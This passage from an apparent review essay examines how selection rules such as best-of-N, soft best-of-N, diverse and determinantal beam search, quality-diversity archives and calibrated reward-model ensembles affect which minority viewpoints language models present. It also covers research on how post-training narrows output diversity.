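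### The same question should get the same answer

Suppose two sisters separately ask a chatbot, in the same words, whether their mother should move in with one of them. The chatbot tells one that it's a good idea and the other that it's a bad one, only because of a random draw inside the program. We would object if a benefits office decided claims this way, even if its decisions matched the national spread of opinion, because people in the same position are owed the same treatment.

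Distributional pluralism makes such differences common. If a model gave the three survey answers in their 2022 proportions, two people asking the same question would get different answers about 60 per cent of the time. Best-of-four selection that always ranked "good idea" first and "bad idea" last would cut this to about 8 per cent. A defender can fairly say that selection makes the service more equal.

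Consistency is also worth more if it reflects the facts of the case and not its wording. When Chandak and colleagues reworded the value-laden sentences in their medical cases, three leading models changed their recommendation less than 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the wording stayed the same. Reversing the ethical considerations, a change that ought to matter, raised the figure to 23 per cent.

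But giving everyone the same answer can treat them unequally if their values differ. A patient who disagrees with one doctor's priorities can see another, whereas asking the same model again will usually produce the same recommendation. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each decision-maker gave to the four values. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy 6 to 13 per cent of the weight, while the physicians as a group gave it 44 per cent. These estimates are uncertain because the ranking of values often changed when other physicians relabelled the cases. Most of the other models fell within the range of individual physicians. The 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, so a patient could get a real second opinion, but only by consulting a different model.

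Random variation would not solve this, because a patient who cares most about independence gains little from a system that respects it on 44 runs in 100. It would be fairer to base the recommendation on what each patient says matters, using the same method for everyone. This approach is called steerable pluralism, but it carries a risk. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with opinions from about 1,200 Reddit threads and found that the answers covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. Someone who mentions a belief in passing may not want to hear only from people who share it.

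The equal-treatment argument also gives little support to reward models in particular. If developers wanted identical answers, they could make the language model choose the most probable token at every step, which removes nearly all the variation without scoring any answers. Best-of-N can leave much of that variation in place. In the earlier example with Gumbel noise, the minority answer kept an 8.4 per cent share however long the search ran, so two users would still get opposite answers about 15 per cent of the time.

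### Findings that would count against this view

The most direct test would take one language model, vary the number of candidates from 1 to 64, and ask people with different views whether the winning answer represents them. If coverage fell as the number of candidates grew, the single answer would not make up for the lost variety. Coverage could also rise, since a reward model that gives long answers higher scores would select answers with room for more views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues took one answer from each model, with no search, so their results don't show whether coverage rises or falls.

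Researchers could test the argument from quality by giving the discarded drafts to fact-checkers and to people who hold the views in them. If many drafts passed both checks, the argument would be seriously weakened. Another language model would be a poor substitute for either group, because it might be biased against the same drafts as the reward model.

Judging whether selection treats users equally requires a different comparison. The defence of narrower answers would be weaker if selection made answers depend more on a user's dialect or on a belief mentioned in passing. It would also be weaker if some patients said they valued independence over safety, others said the reverse, and selection still gave them all the same recommendation. Chandak and colleagues leave open whether models can adopt different priorities on request.

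## The case for search that keeps different answers, and how it works

Some researchers accept that a system should filter out bad answers but object to returning only the highest-scoring one. They would change the selection rule and leave the language model as it is. The system could pick an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores. It could also lower the scores of candidates that resemble ones it has already kept, reserve a place for each kind of answer, or score answers with several reward models whose ratings differ as people's do. Several of these methods come from image captioning, translation or robot design and were not meant to represent public opinion, so we have to check what each one guarantees when the answers are opinions.

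### Drawing the winner by lot

Soft best-of-N makes the smallest change to the usual procedure. As *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) sets it out, the system draws N candidates and scores them as before. It then picks one at random, giving candidate i, with score r_i, the probability

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j/\lambda}}$$

The temperature λ sets how much the scores matter. When λ is close to zero, the system always picks the highest-scoring candidate, which is ordinary best-of-N. When λ is very large, every candidate has the same chance of being picked, so the system returns answers in the same proportions as the reference model.

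The four drafts about ageing parents scored 1.9 (duty), 1.4 (cost), 0.8 (no) and 1.7 (it depends). At λ = 1, their chances of being selected are 36, 22, 12 and 30 per cent. At λ = 0.25, they are 63, 8, 1 and 28 per cent. Spreading the selection across drafts lowers the average score from 1.9 under best-of-N to 1.79 at λ = 0.25 and 1.60 at λ = 1.

As N grows, the results approach the distribution that ideal training with a KL penalty would produce, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/λ) and the total rescaled to 1. Soft best-of-N gets there without any training. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most

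$$\frac{1}{N}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)$$

Bringing this bound below 0.1 nats requires 3 candidates at λ = 1 and 132 at λ = 0.25, so a stronger preference for high scores (smaller λ) requires much more computation. The bound limits divergence in the direction that would be infinite if soft best-of-N dropped an answer that the ideal distribution keeps. It therefore rules out losing any such answer completely, which the usual KL limit does not.

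The lottery is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise of scale λ to every score and taking the maximum, so we can easily calculate how much it helps a minority viewpoint. The 20 per cent view in the earlier Gumbel example would keep its 8.4 per cent share at λ = 1, but only 0.5 per cent at λ = 0.25. The developer chooses the amount of noise in the lottery, whereas in ordinary best-of-N it depends on how erratic the reward model is.

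But the lottery picks candidates by score, regardless of their content. A draft with a dangerous mistake and a draft with an unpopular opinion have the same chance of winning if they have the same score, so raising the temperature to give the opinion a better chance also helps the mistake.

### Penalising resemblance

Another approach compares the candidates with one another. Ordinary beam search tends to fill up with near-copies, because the best few partial answers often share an opening. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, divide the beams into groups and penalise each group for resembling the earlier ones. With six beams in three groups, each group runs a small beam search of width two. At every step, group 1 extends its partial answers as usual. Group 2 then does the same, but any extension that resembles group 1's latest choices loses points. Group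 3 loses points for resembling either of the others. Group g ranks each possible extension y by

$$\log P(y \mid x) - w\sum_{h<g} \mathrm{sim}(y, Y_h)$$

where Y_h is what group h has written so far and w is the strength of the penalty. Vijayakumar and colleagues used the language model's own log-probability as the score, though a process reward model's score could take its place.

The method never penalizes the first group, so it always does at least as well as an ordinary beam search as wide as one group. It also adds little running time, because the groups can work in parallel, each one step behind the group before it. An answer of T tokens with G groups therefore takes T + G steps.

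This method does not guarantee that a second opinion appears among the answers. Suppose the model opens its answer about ageing parents with "Yes" 70 per cent of the time, "It" (as in "It depends") 20 per cent and "No" 10 per cent. The log-probabilities are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Three groups of one beam each choose an opening word in turn, and each earlier use of a word lowers its score by w. With w = 0.5, all three groups open with "Yes". With w = 1.5, the openings are "Yes", "It" and then "Yes" again, because one penalty on "Yes" still leaves it ahead of "No". "No" appears only when w exceeds 1.95. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that penalty strengths from 0.2 to 0.8 worked well on most of their tasks, and that much larger values produced ungrammatical text.

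People valued the variety when asked to choose between captions from the two methods, preferring those from diverse beam search about 60 per cent of the time. The figure was about 50 per cent for simple pictures and about 83 per cent for the most complex ones. Variety may also matter more for questions with more than one defensible answer, but one caption can be better than another without representing anyone's point of view.

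Determinantal selection judges a whole set of candidates at once. The system gives each answer a quality q and each pair of answers a similarity s, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). It arranges these in a square table of numbers, a matrix, and looks for the subset of answers whose part of the matrix has the largest determinant. For two answers the calculation is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} q_1^2 & q_1 q_2 s \\ q_1 q_2 s & q_2^2 \end{pmatrix} = q_1^2\, q_2^2\,(1 - s^2)$$

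The result is large when both answers are good and different, and zero when they are identical, however good they are. Suppose a first answer, with quality 0.90, says children owe their parents care. A second, with quality 0.88, makes the same argument in nearly the same words. A third, with quality 0.70, says sharing a home strains marriages. The first two have a similarity of 0.95, and the third has a similarity of 0.20 to each of them.

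| Pair kept | Sum of qualities | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1.78 | 0.061 |
| First and third | 1.60 | 0.381 |
| Second and third | 1.58 | 0.364 |

Choosing the top two by score gives the user the same view twice. Maximizing the determinant selects the first and third answers instead, by a wide margin. But the third answer would still have beaten the second with a quality of only 0.29, so a rule that penalizes repetition this strongly can select a poor answer simply because it is unusual.

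*Determinantal Beam Search* (Meister, Forster and Cotterell, 2021) applies this idea at every step of a beam search. It multiplies the similarity matrix by a weight w and adds the qualities to its diagonal, so a developer can control how much the differences between answers count. For two answers, the determinant becomes (q₁ + w)(q₂ + w) − w²s². At w = 0 this is ordinary beam search, and in the example the third answer replaces the second once w exceeds about 0.55.

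Finding the best subset exactly is infeasible for large pools, so Meister and colleagues build it greedily, adding whichever candidate raises the determinant most. On German-to-English translation with 20 beams, the share of distinct word sequences in the output was 0.19 with this method and 0.16 with ordinary beam search. The median translation scored about the same on a standard quality measure (26.2 for both).

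*D5P4* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026), a variant for diffusion language models, shows that the selection itself can add little time. These models start from a fully masked text and fill in words throughout it over repeated passes. At each pass, the system makes several versions of every draft. It keeps exactly one version of each, so the surviving drafts can't all descend from the same one, and it chooses the combination with the largest determinant it can find. Selection took 47 milliseconds per pass, compared with about 929 milliseconds for running the model.

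As Lys and colleagues increased the weight on difference, quality held steady up to a threshold, after which the text rapidly became less natural. Diverse beam search had the same kind of threshold but reached it sooner. A developer would have to find the safe range by experiment, and a given minority viewpoint might still not appear within it.

### Different words for the same opinion

All these methods depend on how they measure similarity, which is their main weakness. Meister and colleagues measure it by shared sequences of words. Vijayakumar and colleagues tested several measures, and the simplest, which penalises reusing the same word at the same position, did best. The sentences "Sharing a home with ageing parents is a good idea" and "Sharing a home with ageing parents is a bad idea" share nine of their ten words, so a word-based penalty treats them as near-duplicates and tends to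 drop one. "Grown children should take their mothers and fathers in" has almost no words in common with the first sentence but expresses the same view. A search that rewards different wording could therefore keep both sentences in favour of sharing a home and discard the one against it.

When determinantal beam search translated a German sentence about a raffle at the end of an event, it returned "Finally, a raffle was held", "A raffle was held at the end", "At the end a raffle was held" and two similar sentences. This is a success in translation, where every output should mean the same thing, but on a question of opinion it would be five paraphrases of one view. Diverse beam search did worse on another sentence from the same test, returning "But telling the truth is not a crime" for four of its five outputs.

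*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, by Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), describes a search method that never produces the same sequence of tokens twice. The method writes out the most probable answer, returns to the most probable fork it has not yet explored, takes the other token and completes the text from there. This saves computation because answers can share their openings. But different tokens often lead to the same conclusion. Li and colleagues also stop a branch early when it repeats ten tokens in a row from an earlier one, and over 85 per cent of the stopped branches would have reached the same final answer.

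The usual remedy is to use embeddings, which represent words or texts as lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with related meanings are close together. This catches paraphrases that share no words, but texts with related meanings can still disagree. "Good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts, so their embeddings tend to be close, and the embeddings of two essays on opposite sides of a question can be close because the essays share a topic. In Lys and colleagues' test on short factual questions, the average similarity between answers was 95.2 per cent with determinantal selection and 96.1 per cent with a best-of-N method, on a scale where identical texts would score 100 per cent. We can't tell from these figures whether any of the answers disagreed.

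The same study does show that such variety can extend to conclusions. On grade-school mathematics problems, at least one of four answers was correct 59.3 per cent of the time with determinantal selection, compared with 54.5 per cent for four independent samples. Accuracy for a single answer was practically unchanged, so the extra variety included different final answers, not just different wording. This is easy to check in mathematics, where the answers are numbers, but nobody can compare positions on family duty so mechanically.

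### A place for each kind of answer

The determinant works with any measure of similarity, including one based on opinions. Suppose a classifier set the similarity to 1 for two answers that take the same position and to 0 otherwise. Two answers with the same position would then have a determinant of zero, so the search would keep both only if it had no alternative. This amounts to sorting answers into categories and keeping the best in each, as quality-diversity search does.

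*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced the standard algorithm. A user chooses a measure of quality and some features of interest. For a robot, the measure of quality might be speed, and the features might be height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals produces a grid of cells, called an archive. The program fills some cells with random designs, then repeatedly picks a stored design, alters it, and measures the quality and features of the result. It stores the new design in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-quality design. Designs compete only within their own cell, so a light robot cannot replace a heavy one, even if the light one is faster.

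For opinions, that would mean a high-scoring "good idea" answer could never displace the only "bad idea" answer. But Mouret and Clune caution that some cells may stay empty, either because no solution fits them or because the search never finds one. An archive can therefore protect a minority viewpoint once the model has written it, but cannot ensure that the model writes it in the first place.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) tried this on opinions. One language model wrote short pieces about eating vegetables and plant-based food, and another judged their quality and where they fell on a grid from negative to positive. Each run had 2,000 rounds, and each round needed one call to write a piece and further calls to judge it. Best-of-N normally uses far less computing.

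The archive clearly beat every alternative when the language model rated the texts, on a score that combines quality with coverage of the categories. Human raters saw much less difference between the archive and sampling many texts from a fixed prompt. Averaged over the opinion pieces and two story-writing tasks, their combined scores were 0.772 for the archive and 0.767 for the fixed prompt, and they rated the individual texts from the fixed prompt higher (4.13 against 3.90). The fixed prompt contained a positive, a neutral and a negative example, which may explain why it did well. A search for quality alone had a combined score of only 0.650. The raters were the researchers and some colleagues, and none of them knew which method had produced which text.

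Another experiment in the same paper suggests the search may not always be necessary. GPT-4 wrote poems for a grid of five genres and five moods, such as a dark haiku or a happy limerick. The archive scored 130 after 200 rounds, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance, but it left some cells empty, including limericks. Naming the genre and mood in each request fixed this, but the archive then did only about as well as a program that asked for poems of a random genre and mood and never reworked earlier ones. If a developer already knows that the positions on ageing parents are "good idea", "bad idea" and "depends", asking for the best case for each might work as well as a long search and take only three requests.

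Which drafts survive then depends on the list of categories. If the cells are the three survey answers, only three of the four drafts from the earlier example survive. The argument from cost (1.4) and the argument from duty (1.9) both support "yes", so the search keeps only the argument from duty. If the cells are reasons, all four drafts survive. Someone who thinks families should live together to save money, and who finds talk of duty oppressive, is represented only when the cells are reasons.

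An archive also doesn't track differences that nobody listed. When *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* sorted stories about a spy and a politician by which of them was the hero, many neglected how the two characters dealt with each other. Recent work often uses categories that are unrelated to opinions. *DEI* (2026), for example, sorts small programs that battle inside a simulated computer by features such as how much of its memory they access.

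*VISPA* (2026) uses human values as the categories. For each prompt, a classifier rates the relevance of every value in a fixed list, and the system writes a perspective from each of the six most relevant. Choosing by relevance gave better pluralistic alignment than choosing six values at random. But this means the classifier determines which values are represented. If it rated religious obligation as irrelevant to a question about housing, generating more candidates would not restore that perspective.

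Who should draw up the list is partly a political question. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish how we want a model to behave from whose preferences it should reflect, which could be those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. The right categories depend on which group is chosen. In Georgia, where nearly everyone in the European survey accepted a duty to care for parents, the main disagreement may be about which child should do it, and three cells for "good idea", "bad idea" and "depends" would not capture that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study derived its viewpoints from how participants voted on one another's statements, which gives the people concerned more say than a developer's list does. But this method requires a new round of voting for each question, and a chatbot answers millions of different questions.

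### Reward models that split as people do

Another proposal needs no list of viewpoints. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward model with a small set of them, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the weighted share of reward models that prefer the first matches the share of annotators who do. If 60 annotators in 100 prefer "good idea" to "bad idea", reward models with 60 per cent of the weight should rank it higher and the rest should rank it lower. In symbols, the set's prediction is

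$$\hat{p}(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}\left[r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)\right]$$

where α_j is the weight of reward model j and the bracket counts 1 if that model prefers the first answer and 0 if not. The calibration error is the squared difference between this prediction and the annotators' true share, averaged over many pairs.

The reward models are trained in stages. The first learns to predict the share of annotators who preferred each answer, whereas common practice keeps only the majority's choice. The next learns what the first got wrong, the program readjusts all the weights, and the process repeats. The data need not identify the annotators or their groups. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for a given error is at most proportional to one divided by that error, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set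 is computationally intractable in general, so they train in stages and accept an approximation.

They tested the method on four datasets, training up to eight reward models on each from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In many cases, two to four reward models together had a lower calibration error than any single one could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six. The minimum error for a single model was calculated using only which answer it ranks higher. When preferences between two answers split 60–40, such a model predicts 100–0 and has an error of 0.16. A single model could still express the 60–40 split through the size of the gap between its scores, so the comparison is a little unfair to single reward models in general, though it is fair to best-of-N, which also uses only the ranking. One dataset used scores from other models in place of human annotators.

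Suppose the reference model writes "bad idea" on 20 runs in 100, and 40 per cent of annotators prefer it. With one pooled reward model that always ranks "bad idea" lower, best-of-four returns it 0.16 per cent of the time. If the system instead runs best-of-four with one reward model picked at random from a calibrated set, according to the weights, it returns "bad idea" about 24 per cent of the time. With 16 candidates, the figure rises to 39 per cent, close to the annotators' 40 per cent. Unlike the other rules in this section, this one makes how often a view appears depend directly on how many people hold it. Drawing more candidates also helps the minority, whereas it hurts them under the pooled model. The example assumes that each reward model consistently ranks the same side higher, and that the annotators resemble the people who will read the answers.

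Knowing how people split on every pair of answers is not enough to determine how often each answer should come first. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers "good idea", "depends", "bad idea", and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50, and nobody puts "depends" first. In a second population, half the people rank them "depends", "good idea", "bad idea", and the rest rank them in reverse. Every pair again splits 50–50, but half the people put "depends" first. A set of reward models that matches these pairwise splits is perfectly calibrated for both populations, whether it returns "depends" half the time or never. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that overcoming it would take richer data, such as people's rankings of several answers.

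Another part of the theory also puts small groups at risk. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer who wants to avoid extreme reward models can remove those that disagree with the population far more than necessary, with limited damage to calibration. Suppose 10 per cent of annotators disagree with the other 90 per cent on every pair. Their reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 90 per cent of the time, nine times as often as the majority's does, so a developer might well treat it as an outlier. Removing it adds an error of only 0.1², or 0.01. As with a limit on KL divergence, the overall figure can be good even when a small group's view is lost completely. The calibration error would be the same whether that group was a dangerous fringe or a religious minority.

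The computing required grows with the size of the set, since each reward model needs its own training run. Halpern and colleagues also envisage training a separate language model for each reward model, and a company would have to store and run all of these language models.

### Showing one answer or several

Keeping different candidates during a search does not mean that the user will see them. Diverse beam search and determinantal selection both end with a list, but if the system then returns only the highest-scoring item, the person asking about their parents gets the argument from duty (0.90), as they would have under best-of-N. Exploring more widely sometimes produces a better top answer, as Vijayakumar and colleagues found with captions, but the user still does not see the other views.

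One way to avoid this is to show the whole list. *SPADE* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search designed for that purpose at Meituan, a Chinese company whose app suggests searches for local services. Ordinary beam search tended to fill the few slots with rewordings of one request. The new version leaves the top candidate's score alone and gives the others a bonus that grows further down the list, so the best suggestion keeps its place and the rest have more room to differ. In a one-week trial, the complete system raised the click rate on suggestions by 1.88 per cent. Wang and colleagues had also changed the training and the handling of location, so the gain can't be credited to the search step alone. A list suits suggestions of a few words better than it suits advice, because reading three essays on ageing parents takes three times as long as reading one.

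A system can also return a single answer and vary it between users, as soft best-of-N does. Over many users this can move the output towards distributional pluralism, but each person still sees only one view and can't tell that a random draw chose it. The objection about the two sisters who get opposite advice fully applies here. The system can instead merge the surviving candidates into one text, which gives everyone the same answer and aims at Overton pluralism.

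Halpern and colleagues describe all three uses for their reward models, and a fourth in which the user's stated preference decides which model answers. They suggest random sampling mainly for creative work and recommendations, and a range of views for open-ended advice. On highly contested or sensitive subjects, they think a neutral answer, or occasionally a refusal, is often safer than reproducing the public's disagreements, but they warn that a neutral answer can still frame the question in a biased way.

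## Are minority answers there before selection begins?

Every search method described so far chooses among answers the language model has written. If the model never expresses a view, best-of-N cannot return it, and neither can an archive with a place reserved for it. Anyone who blames selection for the loss of minority viewpoints therefore has to show that the candidates contained them. Critics of this explanation reply that training had already removed most of these viewpoints.

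If the model writes an answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once among N independent candidates is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

An answer with a probability of 2 per cent appears among 16 candidates 28 per cent of the time. No selection rule could return it more often than that, even if the reward model always ranked it first. The answer needs 35 candidates for an even chance of appearing and 149 for a 95 per cent chance. If training reduced its probability to 0.2 per cent, it would appear among 16 candidates 3 per cent of the time and would need 347 for an even chance.

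### How training on a reward narrows a model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, first consider reinforcement learning without the KL penalty that developers usually include. If 51 per cent of raters prefer one of two answers, an accurate reward model scores that answer slightly higher, and a language model trained only to maximise the score will give it every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this, in which training virtually disregards minority preferences.

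Even with a perfect reward model, the usual penalty stops the model from matching annotators' preferences, because it pulls the model towards the reference model. In the first section's example, where 60 per cent of annotators preferred the "bad idea" answer, training with β set to 1 raised that answer's share from 20 to only 27 per cent. Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. Ideal training would then reproduce the 60–40 split. In tests on two small models, the change reduced the KL divergence from the reward model's preferences by 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B and 29 per cent for Llama-2-7B.

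How far the model narrows depends on the strength of the penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare any two answers under ideal training:

$$\frac{\pi^{\star}(y_1)}{\pi^{\star}(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, e^{\beta\,(r_1 - r_2)}$$

As in the first section, a larger β means a weaker penalty (the paper uses β for the inverse). Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often and 51 per cent of raters prefer the first. After training, the first answer's share is 51 per cent with β at 1, 60 per cent at 10 and 98 per cent at 100. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a value of 1,000 as common. At that value, a score difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

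If two answers have the same score, the exponential is 1 and their relative shares stay as they were in the reference model, so the rarer one can catch up only by scoring higher. If the reference model writes one answer 98 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, 98 per cent of raters must prefer the rarer answer for the two to become equally common with β at 1, but only 60 per cent with β at 10. A weak penalty thus helps a rare answer that most raters prefer, and quickly eliminates one that most of them like less. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy adds just enough to the scores of rare but good answers to make all the good answers equally likely. That prevents collapse, but it doesn't match each answer's share to its support among the public.

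Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training can widen the gap even between equally good answers. In their simplified model, each update raises an answer by its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is the amount by which its score beats the average. Suppose a model gives two good answers on 60 and 20 per cent of runs and a bad one on the remaining 20 per cent, with scores of 1, 1 and 0. The average score is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. The update is therefore 0.12 for the common one but only 0.04 for the rare one, and the gap between them grows. In GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis, equally good answers keep their relative shares. The results differ because Sinha and colleagues' equation leaves out the penalty. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each score by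 the answer's frequency. This brought the model's distribution about 90 per cent closer to the target than ordinary training did on a two-dimensional grid, but only about 30 per cent closer on a four-dimensional one. They also tested it on hypothesis-finding puzzles and molecules, but not on opinions.

### Raters prefer familiar text

A reward model can also favour common answers because the raters did. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They tested for it with 6,874 pairs of answers from an existing set of human ratings. Raters had judged the two answers in each pair, both to the same prompt, equally correct. Raters still tended to find the more conventional answer more helpful, where "conventional" means that a base model gives the text a higher probability. Familiar text may also be clearer, so some of this preference could reflect quality.

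The researchers write the raters' score as the answer's real merit plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, and estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. Putting that score into the formula for ideal training gives

$$\pi^{\star}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\; e^{\beta\, r_{\text{true}}(y)}$$

Any exponent above 1 shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. With α at 0.57 and β at 1, an answer's probability falls from 2 per cent to 0.22 per cent when the only alternative is equally good. Its chance of appearing among 16 candidates falls from 28 per cent to 3.5 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because α was estimated from the average log-probability per token instead of the log-probability of the whole answer.

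The exponent applies to individual texts, so it also penalises a view that people express in many different ways. Suppose two equally good views each make up half of a model's answers, but one is spread evenly over 100 wordings and the other over ten. With the same exponent of 1.57, the view with 100 wordings falls from 50 to 21 per cent of answers. A reward model that learned this bias would apply it again if used for best-of-N.

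*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy for lost variety that needs no retraining. The user asks once for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and typically gets a varied list. Asking five times for one joke tends to produce the same joke each time. In creative writing, the method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Much of the lost variety was therefore still available from the trained model, at least for jokes, poems and stories.

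### Which stage of training removes the variety

Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot in several stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied the answers were after each stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the intermediate versions. They measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of 16 answers to the same prompt, over 15 kinds of task. Olmo 3's "Think" version reasons at length before answering, and its "Instruct" version answers directly. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

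| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

The Think version lost variety mostly during imitation, before any training on preferences or rewards. The examples it imitated came from just two other models, whose own answers may already have been narrow. Instruct started from the Think version's imitation stage and regained some variety by training on examples from more sources. Models that went straight from the base stage to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent of their variety on average. Olmo's reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, so the process Sinha and colleagues describe could have operated, but it was evidently not the main cause here.

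Across all the tasks, 16 answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct answers, and 16 from the finished models to about 1.8. A search over 16 candidates would therefore have far fewer than 16 distinct answers to choose from. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the Think version lost 78 per cent of the base model's variety. Its answers still often contradicted one another, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected different positions or just inconsistency. The Instruct version's answers contradicted one another less.

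Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38 per cent on a set of programming exercises. Defenders of narrower output can fairly call the loss of wrong answers an improvement, but nobody can split the loss this way for opinions.

How much variety disappears also depends on the model. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 790 questions that test for common misconceptions, and counted how often all ten meant the same thing. This happened on 1.0 per cent of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5 per cent for the chat version. The rate was 5.5 per cent for a small Llama chat model and 1.0 per cent for a Mistral one. These questions have true answers, so agreement may be desirable. But when all the candidates mean the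 same thing, the user sees the same view under any selection rule.

### Whether different models give the same answers

Collecting candidates from several models to avoid the habits of one may add less variety than expected, according to *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The study took 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot use and collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which it reports in detail. In 79 per cent of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine words. Answers to "Write a metaphor about time" formed two clusters when plotted, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller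 one in which it is a weaver.

Similar answers can still satisfy different people, as in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, where eight models together covered more viewpoints than one did.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the programs that would select the answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from six leading reward models and several language models acting as judges. The scores matched the human averages less closely for answers on which raters disagreed and for answers of similar quality. Some decline is expected, because correlations tend to fall when answers differ less in quality, even if the scorer is just as accurate. The result doesn't show that reward models favour particular opinions, but it does mean that the rankings used in best-of-N are less reliable for answers that divide people.

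*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined the study. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, and many other comparisons appeared less often. (The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some answers contained several metaphors.) In 2,150 of the original study's answers, the river's share was 90.2 per cent. So the models concentrated on one idea, but not on two, and "time" was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

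The tail matters for search because it contains the candidates that a selection rule could preserve. A candle appeared in 17 of the 750 answers, or about 2 per cent, much like the rare answer at the start of this section. But 132 answers were lists of several metaphors, mostly from five of the models. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent used the river, and 26 of the 37 metaphors never appeared on their own. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether each model has its own tail. A developer drawing 16 single metaphors from one model might therefore find fewer alternatives than the pooled figures suggest.

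Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the similarity threshold. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to look very different. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, compared with 61.2 per cent of same-request pairs in the original study. Models do repeat themselves more than would be expected from the new comparison, but a score above 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

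Neither study compared models with people, who have also called time a river since antiquity. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made this comparison and found an average similarity of 0.857 among a model's answers and 0.657 among people's answers to the same prompts. The pattern held in every language tested except Basque, where people's answers were more alike than the models'. The study compared repeated answers from one model with answers from about three different people, and one person asked repeatedly might also repeat the same idea. But many users put the same question to one model, so comparing its answers with those of different people is a suitable test of distributional pluralism. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), models also covered less of the human range on three writing tasks and tended to stay near its centre.

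Researchers disagree about the remedy too. Schaeffer and colleagues object to the conclusion that only changes to training can help, but the current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is milder and describes methods applied at answer time as "an important part of the solution". Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the request, and all of them made the answers' embeddings more varied. The most effective rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers the researchers couldn't classify roughly doubled. These results show that prompting changes how answers are distributed, but not that it adds new ideas.

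### Views that people choose but models rarely write

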